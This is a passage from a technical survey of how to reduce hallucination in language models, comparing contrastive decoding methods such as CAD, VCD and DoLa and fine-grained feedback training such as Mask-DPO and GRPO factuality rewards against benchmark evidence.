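The weight $w_p$ applies to the model's memory and $w_c$ to the passage. Both depend on entropy, which measures how widely a prediction is spread over tokens. The method compares the entropy for the real prompt with the entropy for a blank version, in which placeholders replace the question and the passage. A source receives a high weight if it makes the entropy much lower than it is for the blank prompt. If neither source does, most of the weight goes to the abstaining prediction $z_a$.

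To test this, Kim and colleagues built a question set in which the model could answer half of the questions from memory and half of the questions came with a relevant passage. A quarter of the questions met neither condition, and the model should abstain on those. On questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama 3 8B Instruct with CDA answered 52.3% of all questions correctly. Their other scores imply that it answered about 70% of the questions, so it got roughly 18% of all questions wrong and its selective risk was about 25%.

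Adaptive contrastive decoding, a related method that weighs memory against the passage but never abstains, got 62.4% right and 37.5% wrong. Withholding 30% of those answers at random would have left about 44% right and 26% wrong, so CDA was considerably better than chance at choosing when to abstain. It was still too cautious, since about half of its abstentions were on questions the model could have answered from memory or from the passage. CAD did poorly in the same test, with 48.3% correct against 50.0% for just including the passage in the prompt. Many of the passages were irrelevant, and CAD has no way to discount them.

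CDA takes about twice as much computation as greedy decoding. Kim and colleagues have tested it only on short answers with a single passage, and they assume the passage is always factual. Its weights measure how certain a source makes the model, and a false passage can make the model very certain. CDA would give a high weight to the passage that names Spokane as the capital and leave little weight for abstaining.

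## Tests of whether contrastive decoding works as described

Contrastive decoding is supposed to reduce hallucination because subtracting the reference prediction specifically lowers the scores of hallucinated tokens. A higher benchmark score does not prove this, since these methods also change other things. Tests that add a contrast to random sampling should include a comparison with greedy decoding, because removing the randomness may help by itself. The plausibility constraint should be tested without the subtraction, because excluding unlikely tokens can prevent errors regardless of the reference prediction. Another test is to replace the subtraction with an adjustment of similar size that contains no information, such as random noise or a fixed number. If the substitute works equally well, the reference prediction did not cause the improvement.

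The most thorough tests of this kind used models that read images as well as text. Their results may not apply to text-only models, for which the evidence is more limited and in some cases more favourable.

### Extra "Yes" answers

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) resembles CAD, with an image in place of the document. The model processes the original image and a copy distorted by random noise, and VCD subtracts the prediction for the noisy copy. Because the noisy copy contains little visual information, its prediction should rely on learned associations, such as refrigerators with kitchens, and the subtraction should remove them. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) changes the instruction instead of the image, for instance by telling the model that it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) gets its reference prediction by removing most of the image from the later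 layers, keeping only the parts that received the least attention.

The usual test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the correct answer "Yes". In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that VCD mainly makes a model answer "Yes" more often. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of the questions in one subset. VCD raised this to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. In another subset, the model already answered "Yes" too often, to 54.0% of the questions. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

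LLaVA mostly answered "No" when given the noisy images from the first subset, so subtracting this reference prediction shifted its answers towards "Yes" whether or not the object was there.

Yin and colleagues then wrote two deliberately crude methods for comparison. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The second method was more accurate than VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, although it uses no additional information about the image.

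They also tested the plausibility constraint without any subtraction. In their example, LLaVA is asked about a mobile phone that is not in the picture, and it gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling would pick the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the constraint excludes "Yes" because its probability is below the 9.1% cut-off, so the model always answers correctly.

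Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain over sampling, but their figures support a weaker claim. Averaged over the nine combinations, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and VCD raised it by 2.0. VCD was ahead in every combination, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. The constraint alone did beat ICD every time. They also call the gains "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination, but similar scores don't show this, because a crude method can reach the same score as a sound one in a different way. Testing the claim requires examining the adjustments themselves.

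### Does the adjustment depend on the error?

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, by Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, tests contrastive decoding methods on LLaVA-v1.5-7B with 9,000 POPE questions. They took the model's "Yes" answers, of which about 260 were hallucinated and 3,453 were correct, and calculated how far each method shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No". A method that targets hallucination should shift the hallucinated answers further towards "No" than the correct ones.

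They measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a stronger push towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. The last column of the table gives the accuracy when every question receives the method's average shift instead of its own.

| | AUC | Hallucinated answers pushed further towards "Yes" | POPE accuracy | Accuracy with the average shift |
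|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | 96.5% | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 0.639 | 25.7% | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 0.691 | 79.7% | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Greedy decoding scored 85.5%, so only SID improved on it, by 0.4 points. Applying the best single constant to every question scored 86.9%, more than any of the three methods. Bendre and colleagues chose that constant by trying many values on the same questions, which favours it slightly. The average shifts needed no such search and also beat the real adjustments for VCD and SID. A constant cannot distinguish one image from another, so varying the adjustment from question to question lowered VCD's score overall on this benchmark.

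An insensitive test could also produce an AUC near chance, but an adjustment built from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUC of 0.89 in the same test. By layer 8 of 32, such a classifier could tell very reliably whether the object was present, so the model holds the information that VCD would need. The reference prediction also contains much of this information, so the subtraction largely cancels it out.

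The results for SID are less negative than the paper's conclusion suggests. SID pushed both correct and hallucinated answers towards "Yes", but it pushed the correct ones about twice as hard. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this difference because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in SID's shifts. That is a strict test when only 7% of the answers are hallucinations. SID's adjustments contain a modest signal about hallucination, though a constant adjustment still gives better accuracy.

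### Captions

Free description is closer to how people use these models. CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with a list of those in the image. It measures the share of captions that name an absent object and the share of all named objects that are absent. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 images. The table gives the first measure, so lower is better. VCD and SID both include the plausibility constraint.

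| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding performed best throughout. VCD performed worse than its constraint alone on all three models, so the subtraction undid most of the constraint's gain. SID performed better than the constraint alone only on LLaVA.

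On LLaVA they also replaced the subtraction with Gaussian noise, random numbers with the same average and spread as the real adjustments. When noise replaced VCD's adjustments, 51.4% of captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. Replacing SID's adjustments gave 51.5%, practically the same as SID itself. Noise has no special merit here, since the constraint still applied and had already lowered the figure to 53.4% on its own.

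CHAIR does not penalise a caption for leaving things out. *HTDC* (Liu, 2026) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the captions mention. On LLaVA-v1.5, VCD cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 18.2% to 12.2%, but recall fell from 61.9% to 26.5%. The captions named far fewer objects, and a larger share of the objects they named were not in the image. On Qwen3-VL, a model from 2025, VCD cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 9.2%, and recall fell only from 46.8% to 43.4%. This is the best result for VCD among these tests, and it suggests that LLaVA, the model on which researchers have studied these methods most closely, may be a poor guide to newer models.

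Bendre and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They analysed individual adjustments for only one model on one benchmark, POPE. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, and none of their models has more than about 8 billion parameters.

### Comparing true and false objects directly

The subtraction helps only if it raises the true object's score more than the false ones'. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *CONCOR*. They show the model an image and five objects, only one of which is in the image, and compare the subtraction's effect on the true object's score with its effect on the scores of the four false ones. They take all the scores before the plausibility constraint applies and at the same position, so neither the constraint nor a preference for "Yes" can affect the comparison.

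The tests covered VCD, ICD, SID and attentional vision calibration (AvisC), which builds its reference prediction from the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 images.

| | Adjustment favours the true object | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy | Accuracy at triple strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
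| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's adjustments favoured the false objects more often than the true one, and making them stronger made the answers worse, which agrees with Bendre and colleagues. But ICD and AvisC nearly always moved the scores in the right direction, and both improved at triple strength. It is therefore too broad to conclude that contrastive decoding fails on image models. SID and AvisC also raised accuracy on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested, while ICD was erratic. On InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, ICD favoured the true object in only 5.6% of cases and lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

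Chen and colleagues sampled the answers at random, which weakens the accuracy figures as evidence. If the reference prediction ranks the objects as the main prediction does, only less decisively, subtracting it widens every gap between their scores, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Sampling then makes fewer mistakes, but greedy decoding would have avoided them anyway. Their POPE results may show this effect. AvisC raised accuracy from 83.1% to 84.5% by making fewer errors on both present and absent objects, as better recognition would, but greedy decoding with the same model scored 85.5% in Bendre and colleagues' test, which also used 9,000 POPE questions on images from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different code, but it leaves open whether AvisC adds anything to greedy decoding.

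Better scores for single objects also do not guarantee better descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes free descriptions, 48.0% of responses with AvisC contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% without it. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the wording of AvisC's responses. Ordinary decoding hallucinated slightly more when it continued the opening of an AvisC response than when it continued its own. SID lowered the share to 39.0% while mentioning slightly more of the objects that were present.

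### What carries over to text-only models

The drift towards "Yes" matters only for yes-or-no questions, and a noisy image has no exact counterpart in text, but the plausibility constraint is the same in both settings. O'Brien and Lewis (2023) tested the constraint alone on text in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that it brought no significant gain on reasoning problems, whereas the full method did. The subtraction therefore contributed something on text, at least in reasoning and when the model wrote out its steps. No published test of factuality on a text-only model appears to combine greedy decoding, the constraint alone and random noise.

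The closest thing to an independent re-test of DoLa is *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026). It tested seven choices of layers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 200 questions, and all seven scored below greedy decoding, which scored roughly 61%. One scored 58%, only six answers fewer than greedy decoding. The researchers had to write their own version of DoLa because the official code does not support this model.

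By contrast, the ActLCD paper reports a gain of almost 13 points for DoLa on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in judging may explain part of the disagreement. *A Controlled Study* used one model to judge the same 100 answers from greedy decoding under two sets of instructions, and the score was 59% with one set and 83% with the other. Changing the judge's instructions can therefore shift the score by more than any effect reported for DoLa.

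Multiple-choice tests use no judge and no sampling, so a move towards greedy decoding cannot explain gains on them. Sakai and colleagues ran DoLa on ten text models and found higher accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia items for eight of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 63.9% to 67.4%. Accuracy fell for the other two, by 1.7 points for LLaMA-65B and 12 points for Gemma-2-2B. This is reasonable evidence that contrasting layers often helps a model rank a true continuation above false ones, but not that it helps in free writing.

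Results on newer text models are scarce. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is still a standard test model in papers from late 2026. One of these, *Look Before You Leap* (2026), found that DoLa slowed the model by 11% and SLED by 8%. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) tried DoLa on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, and found no improvement in how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded. The researchers suggest that this model's predictions fluctuate from layer to layer instead of developing steadily, as DoLa assumes. Their test concerned reasoning, and whether DoLa or SLED makes such a model more factual remains unknown.

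#### DoLa outside English

DoLa's assumption about layers can also fail in other languages. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, examined the layers of Mistral-7B while it solved mathematics problems in Chinese. The leading predictions were mostly English until the last few layers, where they became Chinese. If DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's predictions, the contrast between a right and a wrong Chinese word has little to do with the facts, because that layer gives neither word much probability.

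They tested five models on the same kind of problems in 11 languages. DoLa lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points on DeepSeek 7B and changed it by −0.5 to +0.4 points on the other four models. Their alternative skips some lower layers but keeps the upper ones, so that the reference prediction is in the right language. It raised average accuracy on all five models by 1.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the model and the rule for choosing layers.

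DoLa also lowered accuracy on English reasoning problems, by an average of 6.5 points for DeepSeek 7B and 3.3 points for LLaMA 3 8B, so language cannot be the whole explanation. These tests measured mathematics, not recall of facts. Still, anyone using DoLa in Thai or Swahili has little reason to expect the gains reported for English.

#### Context-aware decoding

CAD has held up better, at least where the aim is faithfulness to a document. *SFAD* (2026) found that CAD raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for agreement between summaries and their sources from 71.2 to 82.6 on XSum. The gains on three sets of questions with long answers were much smaller, between 0.5 and 2.2 points, and CAD doubled the running time. In *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), a new variant of CAD beat greedy decoding by 6.5 points on average across Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It beat each competing method by 2.0 to 3.9 points,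 so those methods, which include other refinements of CAD, must have beaten greedy decoding by 2.6 to 4.5 points. Because the baseline was already greedy decoding, a switch from sampling to greedy decoding cannot explain these gains.

CAD's gains depend on a conflict between the document and the model's memory. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that CAD scored 13.6% below greedy decoding on average when there was no conflict. Noisier passages lowered CAD's score by 3.4%, compared with 1.1% for greedy decoding. All three papers propose a competitor to CAD, so their researchers had some reason to look for its faults and little reason to exaggerate its gains.

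*Two Views, Two Strengths* also covers the Qwen3 models, released in 2025, but excludes them from the comparison with greedy decoding because their developer advises against that method. Greedy decoding is no longer a neutral baseline for such models. A fair test would start with the recommended sampling settings, add the plausibility constraint alone, and then add the subtraction.

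## Fine-grained feedback: training on errors marked inside an answer

Contrastive decoding compares two predictions without consulting a source. Fine-tuning can bring a source in, because a person or a program first judges the model's answers, and training then favours those that did well. The usual judgment is a single verdict on the whole answer, which is a blunt tool when the answer is long. Suppose a model writes this biography of Marie Curie:

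1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
2. She moved to Paris in 1891 to study.
3. She discovered radium with Ernest Rutherford.
4. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.

The third sentence is false, because she discovered radium with her husband, Pierre Curie. A rater who gives the biography seven points out of ten may well have noticed the mistake, but the score doesn't show which sentence lowered it. Fine-grained feedback attaches a judgment to each sentence or claim.

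### Training on one verdict

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $R(x,y)$. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

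which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities keeps this in check, since unrestrained training tends to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

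Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but needs no separate reward model. It works from the pairs of answers and a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen copy, so $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more likely the answer has become. The parameter $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the copy.

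Suppose the model writes a second biography, in which Curie was born in Kraków, taught at the Sorbonne, had a daughter who also won a Nobel Prize, and died in 1944. The first and last statements are false, so the first biography is preferred because it has three true sentences and the second has two. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it, so $\Delta(y)$ is a sum with one term per sentence. Reducing the loss therefore pushes up the probability of all four sentences in the preferred biography, including the false one about Rutherford, and pushes down the probability of all four in the other, including the two true ones.

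At the start of training, every term is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops to 0.51 if each term in the winning answer rises by 0.5 and each term in the losing answer falls by 0.5. The false sentence about Rutherford contributes as much to that drop as the true one about Warsaw. Over thousands of pairs, such mistakes partly cancel because false sentences appear more often in losing answers than in winning ones, but the training signal remains noisy.

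### Marking errors by hand

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had 15 crowd workers, selected with a qualification test, mark the errors inside each of a model's answers. The questions were ambiguous factual ones from the ASQA dataset, and each came with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant information. The model was T5-large, which is very small by current standards. The researchers first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers, then had it answer the remaining questions for the workers to mark.

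The workers looked for three categories of error. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended but usually agreed on whether a sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore chose a unit of text for each category and trained a separate reward model on it. One of these units, the sub-sentence, is a stretch of text between commas or semicolons.

| Error category | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy of reward model | Weight in training |
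|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% | 69.6% | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% | 0.3 |

The workers checked facts only against the supplied passages. A claim that no passage mentioned counted as an error even if it was true, unless it was common sense, such as a bicycle having two wheels. The second category therefore measures faithfulness to the passages more than factuality. The workers also skipped the fact check for text they had already marked as irrelevant or repetitive.

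The first two reward models return +1 for a unit without an error and −1 for a unit with one. The third compares whole answers, and it picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs. A reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, which suggests that a narrow question is easier to learn than a general one. The reward model for facts is only moderately good. About 68% of the sentences it was trained on contained no error, so a model that never reported an error would reach roughly that accuracy on similar data.

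During reinforcement learning, the token at position $t$ receives the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The first part adds up the scores $R_k$ of the three reward models, each multiplied by its weight $w_k$. Each score is assigned at $T_j^k$, the last token of the unit it applies to. The second part is the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model, where $a_t$ is the chosen token and $s_t$ is the text before it.

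In the Curie biography, a correct factuality model would give +0.5 at the end of the first, second and fourth sentences and −0.5 at the end of the third. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), credits each token with the rewards that follow it, and in this experiment it discounted them by at least 5% for every token in between. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on the words about Rutherford and doesn't affect the fourth sentence, which comes later. Ordinary RLHF would give only a single score, after the true fourth sentence.

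#### Results and cost

On the test questions, the reward model for facts detected no error in 74.9% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after fine-grained training. This measure favours the fine-grained method, which was trained against the same reward model. But the workers also found the fewest factual errors after fine-grained training when they marked answers to 200 test questions. They judged the fine-grained model's answers more complete than those from ordinary RLHF in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and the rest were ties.

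Overall quality improved less clearly. The workers preferred the fine-grained answer for 61 questions (30.5%) and the ordinary RLHF answer for 49 (24.5%), a difference small enough to arise by chance.

In tests that removed one reward model at a time, removing the factuality reward cut the share of sentences free of factual errors on the development questions from 82.5% to 64.0%. This was lower than before reinforcement learning, as the model began answering without using the passages. Changing the weights given to the rewards also shifts the balance between short answers and complete ones.

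Marking errors took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as ranking four answers by preference. That comes to about $4,700 for the 2,853 training questions. Writing an answer by hand took about 15 minutes, yet a T5 model trained on human-written answers to all the questions scored only 75.6% on the factuality measure.

Fine-grained RLHF both locates errors and separates them by kind, so the comparison with ordinary RLHF does not show how much each change contributes. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested location alone by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text, as scored by an automatic detector called Perspective. The average of the worst toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 when the model received one reward per text, and to 0.081 when it received one after every sentence. The experiment measured toxicity rather than hallucination,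 but it used the same detector in both cases, so it is the cleanest evidence that locating errors makes training more effective.

### Automatic preferences

Min and colleagues' professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check a single biography. Because human checking is this slow, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues built preference pairs without human judgments in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten biographies of each person from Llama-1-7B, used GPT-3.5 to split them into atomic claims, and scored each claim. In each pair, they preferred the biography with the higher average score. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs for DPO. A second dataset covered medical conditions, including questions about the common symptoms of a stroke.

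They tried two ways of scoring a claim. In the first, a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking judges whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports the claim, as in FActScore. In the second, which uses no source, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. The second method relies on the finding that models tend to be right when their answers are consistent.

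The score is the same whether or not the most common answer agrees with the claim. For the claim about Rutherford, the question might be "With whom did Marie Curie discover radium?" If 18 of the 20 answers were "Pierre Curie", the claim would score 0.9 despite being false. The method measures how well the model seems to know the subject, so it favours answers that stick to familiar subjects over answers that are right about obscure ones.

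The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer. "Before" refers to the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled answers but before DPO.

| | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, before | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% | 10.8 | 6.3 | 63.0% |
| Wikipedia as judge | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% | 10.9 | 4.5 | 70.7% |
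| Model confidence as judge | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% | 12.3 | 6.9 | 64.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Wikipedia as judge | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Model confidence as judge | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

When Wikipedia was used to judge answers, both models made fewer errors and at least as many correct claims on both tasks. In Llama-2's biographies, errors fell by 61% and correct claims rose by 40%. Using confidence alone reduced errors in biographies almost as well, but those biographies also contained fewer correct claims. On medical questions, it slightly increased Llama-1's errors.

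FActScore provided both the training signal and these test scores, so the model might have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check answers from Llama-1 against the same Wikipedia articles. The share of correct claims rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, at least if Wikipedia is the right source to check against. The 59 people and 50 medical conditions in the tests did not appear in training, but the same kinds of question did.

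The same experiments included DoLa, the decoding method that contrasts layers. By itself, DoLa left accuracy on Llama-2 biographies at 69.6%, about the same as ordinary decoding. Applying it to the models trained with Wikipedia as the judge raised accuracy in three of four cases, most clearly on medical questions with Llama-1, from 70.7% to 76.7%. In the fourth, Llama-2 biographies, it lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 86.5%.

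This method judges each claim separately but averages the judgments before training. DPO therefore still trains only on which of two biographies is better, and the sentence about Rutherford can still become more probable if it appears in the better one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) also works with whole answers, using yes-or-no factuality labels to correct pairs in which preference and factuality conflict.

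### Ignoring the misleading sentences: Mask-DPO

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep the sentence judgments and use them inside the loss. They sample several answers to a question, mark each sentence as correct or hallucinated, and pair the answer that has the largest share of correct sentences with the one that has the smallest. The loss then counts only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the hallucinated sentences of the rejected one:

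$$M_w = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i \text{ correct}} \Delta(s_i), \qquad M_l = \sum_{j\,:\,s_j \text{ hallucinated}} \Delta(s_j), \qquad L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta M_w - \beta M_l\big)$$

The first sum runs over the sentences of the preferred answer and the second over those of the rejected answer. $\Delta(s_i)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO formula, computed for a single sentence given the text before it.

For the two Curie biographies, training would make the model more likely to write the sentences about Warsaw, Paris and the 1911 prize, and less likely to write the claims about Kraków and 1944. It no longer penalises the true sentences about the Sorbonne and Curie's daughter for appearing in the rejected biography. Training also neither encourages nor discourages the false sentence about Rutherford. The model learns to avoid that sentence only if it also appears in a rejected answer, whereas Wu and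 colleagues' method would penalise it wherever it appears. The sentence also remains in the context, so the model learns to write the sentence about the 1911 prize after a false statement about radium.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions with reference documents, covering 2,682 topics. To judge its answers, they used ANAH-v2, a model they had earlier trained to mark hallucinated sentences in answers to this kind of question. They tested the trained model on 177 questions about other topics and on biographies, which were absent from training. Because ANAH-v2 had supplied the training signal, they also scored the answers with FActScore.

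| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct sentences, ANAH-v2 | Supported claims, FActScore | Supported claims in biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| DPO, answers ranked by FActScore | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO, answers ranked by ANAH-v2 | 68.4% | 23.4% | – |
| Mask-DPO, sentences judged by ANAH-v2 | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

The second row is Tian and colleagues' method applied to the newer model. The third and fourth rows differ only in the mask, which added 9.1 points by ANAH-v2's measure and 2.1 by FActScore's. Most of the total improvement came from ordinary DPO. Changing the judge that ranked the answers from FActScore to ANAH-v2 added 11.6 points by ANAH-v2's measure but only 0.8 by FActScore's, so the gain was much larger when the same judge was used for training and scoring.

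The two judges score the trained model very differently. ANAH-v2 accepts 77.5% of its sentences, while FActScore accepts 25.6% of the claims in answers to the same questions. The gap must come from the judges and the sources they rely on, not from the difference in units, because a sentence with several claims should be harder to get entirely right than a single claim.

On biographies, Mask-DPO nearly matched the 40.5% scored by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Unsupported claims fell from an average of 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, though supported claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The biography test is a stronger test of generalisation than Tian and colleagues', because both the people and the kind of task were new, but it did not test the mask separately. Variety in the training questions also helped. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% by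 ANAH-v2's measure, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics.

The source of the answers mattered more than their quality. When Gu and colleagues gave the model the reference document while it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, its score after training was 39.4%, ten points lower than before. Training on answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B, gave a score of 59.4%. Preference training apparently works best when the model could have written both answers under the same conditions.

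### Rewards computed while the model trains

DPO usually works with answers that the developers collected before training began. As the model changes, those answers resemble its current mistakes less and less. In online reinforcement learning, the current model writes new answers at every step and a judge scores them immediately. The three main methods described here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples $n$ answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

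$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

One number therefore covers the whole answer again, but sampling several answers can help locate the error. Suppose the model writes four biographies of Curie that all name Warsaw. In their claims about radium, two name Rutherford and receive a reward of 0, while two name Pierre Curie and receive 1. The advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The effects on the sentence about Warsaw roughly cancel, while the claims about radium receive a clear signal. The comparison works less well when each answer contains a different mistake, which is common when answers are long.

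#### Counting supported claims

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, gave this work some urgency. In tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7% on six benchmarks of long answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. Their remedy is to reward well-supported answers during reinforcement learning:

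$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge considers the answer better than one from the original model, which discourages true but irrelevant statements. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

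If each sentence of the Curie biography counts as one claim, three supported claims out of four give $F/(T+1) = 0.6$. Without the Rutherford sentence, the value would be 0.75. The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. A single true claim scores 0.5, and four true claims score 0.8.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted the claims and checked them against Google search results, following the VeriScore method. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, far too slow for online training, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewrote it to take less than five seconds. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both as the model to train and as the judge of whether an answer was better than the original.

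On the six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. These figures are for $\lambda = 0$, which switches off the detail term. With $\lambda = 0.01$, answers averaged 32.8 supported claims at a precision of 67.1%. The training questions were synthetic and partly modelled on LongFact, but precision also rose on benchmarks they were not modelled on. On biographies, for example, it rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. The final scores came from the original VeriScore, which used different language models but still relied on Google. No people checked the answers.

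DPO on the same kind of data reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but online training did better on answer quality. GPT-4o preferred the online-trained model's answers to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons, against 37.8% for the DPO model's.

Two other papers combine factuality with further rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks long answers against a list of facts prepared before training, and adds rewards for general quality, format and a reasonable length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each of the $N$ steps $z_j$ in the model's reasoning and adds the average to the reward for a correct final answer:

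$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

#### One contradiction, no reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces claim counting with a reward of 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The Curie biography would earn 0 because of the sentence about Rutherford, however many of its other sentences were true.

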